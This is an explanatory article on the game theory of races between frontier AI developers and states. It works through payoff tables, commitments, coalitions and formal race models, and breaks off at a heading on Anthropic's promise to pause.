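# Do coalitions or commitments decide the outcome when rival AI developers race?

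## What are coalitions and commitments in an AI race?

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which each developer gains by being ahead and safety work slows development. The developers are companies and state projects working on the most capable systems of their day (the frontier). A race can end badly even if no developer wants that. A developer that spends six months testing a model may fall six months behind a rival that doesn't, and it knows this when deciding how much to test.

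In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is the fear in each company that its competitors would keep going at full speed while it held back. Some analysts think the solution is for developers to make binding commitments in advance. Others think it matters more which side gathers the most users, allies and signatories. Which approach could work depends on the kind of race.

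### Three kinds of race

Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. A developer that holds back develops more slowly or more safely than it could, and gives up some competitive position. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. How the payoffs rank matters more than their size.

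An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The economist Roger Myerson explains why to look for one in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would act differently from the prediction, making it wrong.

Suppose that racing alone is the best outcome and holding back alone the worst. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

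| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and each developer gets 2 when it could have had 4 if both had held back.

Advocates of racing tend to see the world this way because they expect the winner to gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, so a state that holds back alone would give that lead to an adversary. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view with nearly the same numbers (3 for mutual restraint, 0 for lone restraint, 4 for lone racing, 2 for mutual racing) and then dispute two of them. They lower mutual racing to 1 because haste raises the risk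 of war and of losing control of the AI. They lower lone racing to 3 because a lead may not bring domination if rivals can steal the trained model or sabotage the data centre. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that gives the best result whatever the other side does.

That is right, but only just. With 3 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint, a developer loses nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and it still gains by racing against one that races. The slightest doubt about the rival tips the choice. To get clear of the dilemma they need some extra benefit from cooperating, which they do also argue for. Grant that benefit and the result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

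| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each side's best reply is to copy its rival, so there are two equilibria. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. The table represents a race that both sides fear and would gladly stop if each were sure the other would stop too. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), think the rivalry between the United States and China over superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has this form. A state that won such a race might still end up at war, lose control of the system, or see its own democracy fall to whoever ran the project.

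Whether a developer does better by holding back depends on p, the probability that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above 2/3. (At exactly 2/3 a developer is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium where both choose at random.) If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 2/9. This arithmetic underlies Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still support it. But if holding back alone also means subjugation, and is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises back to 12/19, or about 63%.

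Some evidence suggests that the leaders of AI developers see the race as an assurance game. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Players in an assurance game would talk like that, but so would players in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted to look good. Katja Grace, in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), asks what stops a handful of such leaders from agreeing to pause. That's a fair question in an assurance game, where each leader would want to keep the agreement if they expected the others to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would have a reason to break it even then.

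The remaining table shows the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game, the worst outcome is for both developers to race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of Chicken, a developer does better to give way if its rival races (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and to race if its rival gives way (4 rather than 3). There are therefore two equilibria in which one developer races and the other holds back, and each developer prefers the one in which it races. In a third equilibrium, each races with probability one half, so both race one time in four. Chicken fits an AI race in which two reckless projects at once would bring disaster, but a single one would probably avoid it and keep the prize.

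The facts determine which table describes the actual race, and they can change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they come to see losing control of the AI as worse, the game can become one of trust, and if they see it as bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a mutual pause looks limited at present, but they think it is growing.

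### Commitments, promises and threats

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. Most of the vocabulary for binding oneself in this way comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Its central tactic is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In Schelling's example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now leaves him worse off than walking away, so a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

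A penalty for racing has to exceed what a developer gains by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that gain is 1 against a rival that holds back and 2 against a rival that races. If both developers face a fine of 0.5 for racing, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 1.5 lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3.5 and from mutual racing to 0.5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. With a fine above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could post a fine of the right size when they think their survival is at stake, and they consider a public pledge a fairly weak device.

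A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a declaration that a player will respond to the other side's move in a way the player would by then prefer to avoid. If the player would want to respond that way anyway, it is only a warning. A promise is a commitment to the other party, and a bargain needs one whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Myerson points out that promises and threats are useful for influencing the other player beforehand, but once that player has acted, there is no general reason to carry them out. A promise or threat is credible if its maker would have a reason to carry it out or no way to avoid doing so.

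Which of these a developer needs depends on the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will race if you race" is only a warning, because racing is the better reply anyway. Promising to hold back if the rival does is harder, because keeping the promise means accepting a payoff of 4 instead of 5. In chicken, "I will race if you race" is a real threat, because carrying it out lowers the developer's own payoff by 1, and the developer that first makes the threat believable wins. This creates the danger of a commitment race, in which each player hurries to bind itself before the others do. In the assurance game, developers don't need to bind themselves; they only need evidence that the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about whether a party is complying, from enforcement, which changes that party's payoffs. Verification alone could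 settle an assurance game, but not a prisoner's dilemma played once.

A commitment's effect also depends on whether it has conditions. If one developer in the prisoner's dilemma commits to hold back no matter what, its rival races and gets 5, while the committed developer gets 0. A conditional commitment binds only if others take, or have promised to take, a specified action. If a developer commits to hold back exactly when its rival does, the rival gets 4 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes this point but adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder for one party to construct alone, and that most of those in use are probably contracts among several parties.

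The "if-then commitments" that AI companies publish are also conditional, but on the capabilities of the developer's own model rather than on what rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as requiring extra safeguards when the model reaches a capability threshold, such as a meaningful ability to help novices make biological weapons.

Many statements called commitments are only statements of intention. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the speaker would lose by doing otherwise. Musk's company xAI has written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are grave enough, and it is hard to imagine how xAI could break that statement. OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at critical thresholds is firmer. Even so, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their policies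 for stopping, the best four got 50% and the other eight got 25% or less. In September 2026, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Having evaluators already inside a company would make secret racing harder. Musk replied, "Dario is right," which endorsed Amodei's statement but did not limit Musk's own options.

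A public forecast binds its author even less. When Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026", he was stating an expectation and did not commit himself to any action. Forecasts can still affect a race. Persuading a government that its adversary is certain to race lowers that government's p in the assurance game. If the government races in response, the adversary has a reason to race too.

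### Coalitions and adherents

A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their actions under shared terms. An adherent is a user, company or state that joins one side, standard or agreement. Members of a coalition are adherents, but many adherents do not coordinate with anyone. People who talk about the "winning side" often fail to distinguish between these different ways of joining it.

Governments and companies can form coalitions and make commitments by signing agreements. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Signatories may not carry out the duties they accept. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Eight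 of the twenty failed to follow through on the frameworks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

An alliance with a state can have vaguer terms and stronger ties. The US government wrote in its AI Action Plan that "the United States and its allies" must win the race, and an ally in that sense may come to depend on American chips and protection. Schelling suggested that a strong country's defence treaty with a weak one is best seen as a way for the strong country to give up an embarrassing freedom of choice, which would make the alliance itself a commitment.

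Customers can help a developer without promising to hold back or to race. A hospital that builds its records system on one company's model helps pay for the next model, and the cost of switching may keep it from leaving. Such customers can also attract others through a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it.

Signing an open letter is a weaker commitment than any of these. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, as Roussel and colleagues recount. No leading developer paused, and most of the signatories were not training frontier models themselves.

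### The two claims

According to the commitment claim, the outcome of a race depends on what each party has bound itself to do. If so, changing the members' commitments should change the pace of development even when each side's membership stays the same, and adding members who commit to nothing should have no effect on the pace. It would count against the claim if rivals slowed down together with no penalty for racing, or kept racing despite penalties larger than anything they stood to gain.

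The coalition claim is that outcomes depend on how many members each side has. If the terms stay fixed and one side adds enough users, allies or signatories to become the larger one, it should get its way on the pace of development or the rules, even if its members are free to leave. It would count as evidence against the claim if a small group of tightly bound developers prevailed over a much larger, loosely bound group. Defenders of the claim also need to say beforehand what they are counting, because it is hard to compare twenty states that have no frontier developer with one state that has three.

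Myerson traces this split, which predates AI, to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reduced games to a "coalitional form" that records only the total each set of players can guarantee itself. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game above, a developer on its own can guarantee itself 2 by racing, and the two together can reach 8. The games therefore have the same coalitional form, even though joint restraint breaks down in the prisoner's dilemma and is self-sustaining in the assurance game, because the form leaves out whether each developer will do its part. Reinhard Selten, one of the game theorists who later corrected this omission, noted in 1964 that the cooperative approach had assumed such commitment problems away.

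The number of developers that join a pause can still matter when nothing binds them to it. When a game has several equilibria, players settle on the one they expect others to settle on, so a developer's p may rise above 2/3 just because it sees most of its rivals joining.

In practice a coalition is often made of commitments, so it is useful to ask whether getting rivals to join or getting members to keep their word is the bottleneck. A rough test in the assurance game assumes that a rival outside an agreement races, and that a rival inside it keeps its word with some probability. Then p, the chance that the rival pauses, is the chance that it joins multiplied by the chance that a joiner keeps its word. With 0.9 for joining and 0.6 for keeping, p is 0.54, short of the 2/3 needed for the pause to hold. More recruitment can't fix that, because even certain membership gives only 0.6, but raising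 the chance of keeping to 0.8 gives 0.72, which is enough. If the two starting numbers were swapped, recruitment would be the thing to work on. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, also 0.6, published the frameworks they had promised, and publishing a document was surely among the easiest of their promises.

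## When do rivals hold back without any binding agreement?

The tables above use assumed payoffs. Formal models of an AI race derive payoffs from facts about the technology and the rivals, so researchers can use them to calculate how dangerous racing must be before restraint becomes each developer's own best choice. In several of these models, two rivals hold back without a treaty, contract or fine, as long as both fear a disaster enough and each expects the other to match its restraint. In others, the rivals race however bad the disaster would be. The difference often depends on what a developer expects its rival to do next.

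### An early model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

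The teams choose their precautions once, simultaneously, and the risk of disaster depends on what they know when they choose. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both take full precautions. The risk is 1/3 if each team knows only its own capability, and 5/12 if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by reducing safety, since it would rarely win otherwise. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader has a reason to reduce safety too. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's, and with full enmity it will do so as long as that leaves it any chance of success. The leader can only prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by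 1 or more can be completely safe without being overtaken.

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", though it has exceptions. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, their formulas give a risk of about 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Total ignorance is still safest, with no risk. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. In the first example, going from two teams to five raises the risk under total ignorance from 0 to 60%.

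It's hard to draw advice about secrecy from this model, because the teams move only once. Knowing a rival's capability helps a team decide how much risk to take, but the team can't respond to a rival's restraint with its own. The payoffs also limit how much any team can fear a disaster. At full enmity, a team would prefer even the smallest chance of success to a safe victory for its rival.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

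Roussel and colleagues remove that limit by letting a catastrophe be far worse than defeat. Their two states also choose once. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (winner takes all). C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. The other two variables are the capability gap between the states and σ, a measure of technological uncertainty.

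A state that races and wins takes the 15% risk of catastrophe mentioned earlier, while a state that pauses takes none. But racing also makes a state more likely to win. With σ at 0.1, a state level with its rival wins half the time if both pause and 82% of the time if it races alone.

For each state there are two values of C to find. One is the cost at which it would rather pause than race beside a rival that is pausing, and the other is the cost at which it would pause even while its rival races. For level rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues put these at about 1.59 and 8.86. That gives three of their four "worlds":

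| Cost of catastrophe, C | Stable outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

If C is 5, for instance, a state considers the gap between defeat and catastrophe five times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. It would then gladly pause if its rival paused too, but it would race if it expected its rival to race.

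The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice. It then pauses, even against a racing rival, once C exceeds 0.97. The laggard has much less to lose and won't pause until C exceeds 3.66. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.66, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard knows this. A clear lead therefore makes it harder to get both states to pause, but easier to get a pause that doesn't depend on trust.

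A smaller prize helps too. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for level rivals to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16. In the equations, σ controls how much luck decides the winner, and the more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

The 15% is probably the weakest assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of over 2,700 in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But in the model, the figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. If racing gave the same boost to a state's odds at only a 5% risk, the two thresholds would rise to about 6.8 and 32. A government that believes it can get most of the speed with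 a third of the danger would therefore have to fear catastrophe much more before it paused.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race.

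### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Real developers choose repeatedly, watching each other and adjusting, while safety research makes progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh include all of this in one model.

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing means letting the frontier (the capability of the more advanced firm) rise exactly as fast as this threshold.

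A disaster can happen at any time while the frontier is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The hazard, meaning the rate at which a disaster arrives if it hasn't happened yet, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the hazard, which lasts until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

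Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α greater than β.

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at the proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. If both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at the rate r, development costs nothing, and each firm sees the other's capability immediately.

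Start both firms level, right on the safety threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no risk. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, profits grow faster, but the frontier pulls away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh condense the resulting danger into a single number, the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing one. Racing is then worth

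1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

Their main theorem compares h with two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. (The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and not on how the firms got there.)

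The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace instead of racing. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms would rather take the risk. They couldn't agree to pace even if they trusted each other completely, because either one can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever the other does.

The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up when it slows down alone. It loses more by slowing alone because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which the outcome depends on expectations is wider when each firm's progress harms the other more. If β were close to zero, this range would almost vanish, and the level of danger alone would determine whether the firms race or pace.

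### Why neither firm can choose the outcome alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Pacing together is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, and racing together is worth 1/2.9 = 0.3448, so both firms would prefer to pace together.

Now suppose one firm expects the other to race no matter what. If the two are level, the firm would lose profits by slowing down without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on the frontier, which its rival would still set.

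A firm that is ahead can at least hold back for a while without risk. In the example, the leader is at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it paces while the rival races, the gap closes at speed 1/2 and the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Nobody faces any risk until then, and the leader earns 0.1504 for each unit of its initial profit. Its profit rate is the same at the end as at the start, but discounting multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.5488.

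Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does after catching up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and its total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396, which is less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. If the rival begins to pace instead, the leader's total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699, which is more than it would have got by racing.

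The same formulas show how this changes with the danger:

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows, rival never does | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

In the last row, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains from acting safely for a while, so everyone racing is no longer an equilibrium.

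The middle row is an assurance game played over time, and the ability to watch and respond makes a large difference to how much trust it takes. In the one-shot assurance game described earlier, a developer needed to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. Here, the leader risks losing about 0.005 to gain about 0.025, so it should slow down if it sees more than roughly a 17% chance that the rival will pace after catching up. It can afford to be this trusting because it will see at once if the rival keeps racing, and can then race too. (Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while.)

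When everything is visible, a firm that is pacing has no reason to dash ahead, because its rival would race along just behind it. The dash would win no lasting lead, and the firm would end up with 0.3448 instead of 0.4.

Fudenberg and Koh get the same result from a cruder strategy, the grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one deviates, and then both race forever. They prove it for a much broader class of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, the firms can pace forever from a level start exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing, at every capability level they will pass through. The threat to race is credible because mutual racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm would want to stop racing once the punishment had begun.

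In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Amodei as saying in January 2026 that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" on a mutual slowdown. In the middle range, as in any assurance game, firms can hold back without one if they expect each other to do the same, and a public statement or a meeting might be enough to create that expectation. But they will also race if they expect each other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument about states, that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

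However, pacing only works if the firms start early enough. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the firms prefer to race on. Pacing also isn't always the most profitable form of cooperation. When the firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that is more profitable for both but less safe than pacing, in which the firms take turns at risky development.

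*Racing to Ruin* uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful answer. The model has no safety threshold, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race does not pass a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped for good no longer has anyone to race against and prefers to stop too. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race by stopping first.

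Rivalry still raises the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that cares only about its own progress stops when the hazard reaches 0.3, at 1.0 on the technology scale. If the firms also compete for market share, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, at 3.5 on that scale. However, a stop that nobody can reverse is itself a commitment, and most pauses that developers have discussed would be easy to reverse.

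### Changing the assumptions

**More than two developers.** Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. In the main scenario, three labs each choose 50%, the period takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, the share falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five labs, they rise to 95% and 81%. (Gan sets the parameters so that three labs produce the 50% and 75%, so the comparisons between cases tell us more than the levels do.)

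A single rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The labs race anyway because each would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas the joint rule requires only 0.25. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates.

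Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and sticks to it, so no lab can punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. Gan lists this as a limit of the model. Where firms can respond to each other, the number of firms may matter less. Fudenberg and Koh note that the stopping argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows that all the others will see that it has stopped.

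Gan also finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace the joint rule would set. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable a rival is makes matters worse, but sharing the capability itself would remove the lead that teams cut corners to win. Real publication falls well short of Gan's ideal because it comes late, leaves things out, and reaches foreign rivals too.

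**A disaster that hits everyone.** It seems natural that a shared disaster would restrain everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it restrains nobody. Two players can each deploy a very powerful AI worth V, at a cost I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a loss D to both of them. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

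- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A player prefers to go first whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With π = 0.5 and I = 10, it deploys once V exceeds 20. But if D is 100, deployment only breaks even when V reaches 120. Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

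The algebra is right, but it compares only two possibilities, and in both of them somebody deploys now. Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, and both players could wait until safety research had raised π to 0.9. Deploying now is worth 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, and letting the rival deploy now is worth −500. If both wait, even the player that eventually loses the race gets −100. So each player should deploy first if it expects its rival to deploy now, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. This is an assurance game again, and a larger D makes waiting together more attractive. Tan defends the narrower comparison on the grounds that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may fairly describe the last days of a race, but it assumes that each player expects its rival to deploy, and that expectation decides the outcome.

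The cancellation also requires that the disaster hurt both sides equally. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research in which a catastrophe hurts everyone, but causing one is also bad for the responsible firm's business. Any extra loss that falls only on the firm at fault does not cancel, so it gives that firm a reason to wait.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when safety advances at a fixed rate, a faster rate favours pacing because firms that pace give up less growth. The three cases below all have a hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, with α and β as before. At g = 1/2, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If safety work sped up to g = 3/4, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and only pacing would be an equilibrium. If it slowed to g = 1/20, the cutoffs would rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and only racing would be.

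In reality, g probably depends on what the developers do. A firm that paces can move researchers and computing power into safety, which would raise g and make pacing easier to sustain. But some safety research needs the newest models to study, so a long pause might lower g. In Gan's model, if labs learn nothing about safety while they wait, delay only prolongs their exposure to danger, so neither racing labs nor labs following the joint rule would slow down.

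### What if developers disagree about the risk?

All of these results assume that the players agree about how dangerous racing is, but actual estimates differ widely. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%, the forecasting team Samotsvety's probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures answer somewhat different questions, but that can't account for all of the spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals will probably disagree about the balance of power.

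Firms can disagree about the size of the hazard and still both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm has this preference if it believes the effective hazard is above 0.5, so one firm could believe it is 0.6 and the other that it is 3.

Mutual restraint breaks down when the firms' beliefs about the hazard fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The second firm values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. The first firm would pace if its rival did, but since its rival always races, its best reply is to race too. If the first firm put the hazard at 1.2 instead, it would slow down while it was ahead, but its caution would no longer reduce the risk once the other firm caught up.

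The same thing happens between states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, although they leave differing beliefs for future work. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, a state that estimates C at 1 will race whatever its rival does. A rival that estimates C at 5 would prefer a joint pause, but it races too. Only a rival that estimates C above 8.86 would pause alone.

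The problem gets worse if each developer thinks it is the safer one. In Tan's model, a player then has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between its own chance of a safe deployment and its rival's. If a player believes its own chance is 55% and its rival's is 50%, with I still at 10 and D at 100, the value at which it deploys falls from about 18 to 9. If D is 1,000, it would deploy a worthless system just to keep its rival from going first. Greater fear of disaster therefore speeds up the race, the opposite of its effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of this reasoning. All three could sincerely believe that their own company is the safest, though at most one can be right.

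A developer can end up racing merely because it suspects that its rival is reckless. In a later part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, and learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. From the outside, a firm can't distinguish a rival that sincerely believes the danger is small from the type that never stops.

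## Can one developer change the race by binding itself?

A developer that fears looking reckless to its rivals could promise to hold back and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. Whether this slows other developers depends on the kind of race and on whether the promise is conditional.

### What a promise does to a rival's choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival's best response to an unconditional promise to hold back is to race. In the assurance game, the same promise works if the rival believes it, because the rival would race only for fear of holding back alone.

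A credible conditional promise works in both games, because it leaves the rival to choose between joint restraint and mutual racing.

| One developer's promise | Rival's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma | Rival's payoffs in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back whatever happens | 4 for holding back, 5 for racing: it races | 4 for holding back, 3 for racing: it holds back |
| Hold back only if the rival does | 4 for holding back, 2 for racing: it holds back | 4 for holding back, 2 for racing: it holds back |

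The conditional promise is also safer for a developer that doesn't know which game it is in. If x is the probability that the race is an assurance game, an unconditional promise is worth 4x on average, which is better than the 2 from mutual racing only if x is above 1/2. A credible conditional promise is worth 4 in either game.

A promise to hold back is harder to make credible in the prisoner's dilemma, though, because only a penalty would stop the developer from racing once its rival has held back. In the assurance game, the developer would keep its promise without a penalty.

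Someone also has to establish what the rival is doing, and what the developer does when it can't tell matters a lot. The developer could promise to hold back unless it catches the rival racing, or to hold back only once the rival has proved its own restraint. These promises differ only when information is imperfect. We assume below that the developer sometimes lacks evidence but is never misled by it.

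Suppose a developer promises to hold back unless it catches its rival racing, and let d be the chance that it catches a rival that races. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that races gets 2 if caught and 5 if not, or 5 − 3d on average. When d is above 1/3, that is less than the 4 it gets by holding back. In the assurance game, the rival never gets more than 3 by racing, so the promise works even if the developer never catches anyone.

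Under the promise that demands proof first, let q be the chance that a rival that holds back can prove it. The rival gets 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, for an average of 4q. Racing gets it 2, so in both games holding back is better only if q is above 1/2. Demanding proof protects the developer from being exploited, but it puts the risk on whichever rival might have held back first. Anthropic has tried something close to each of these promises.

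### Anthropic's promise to pause

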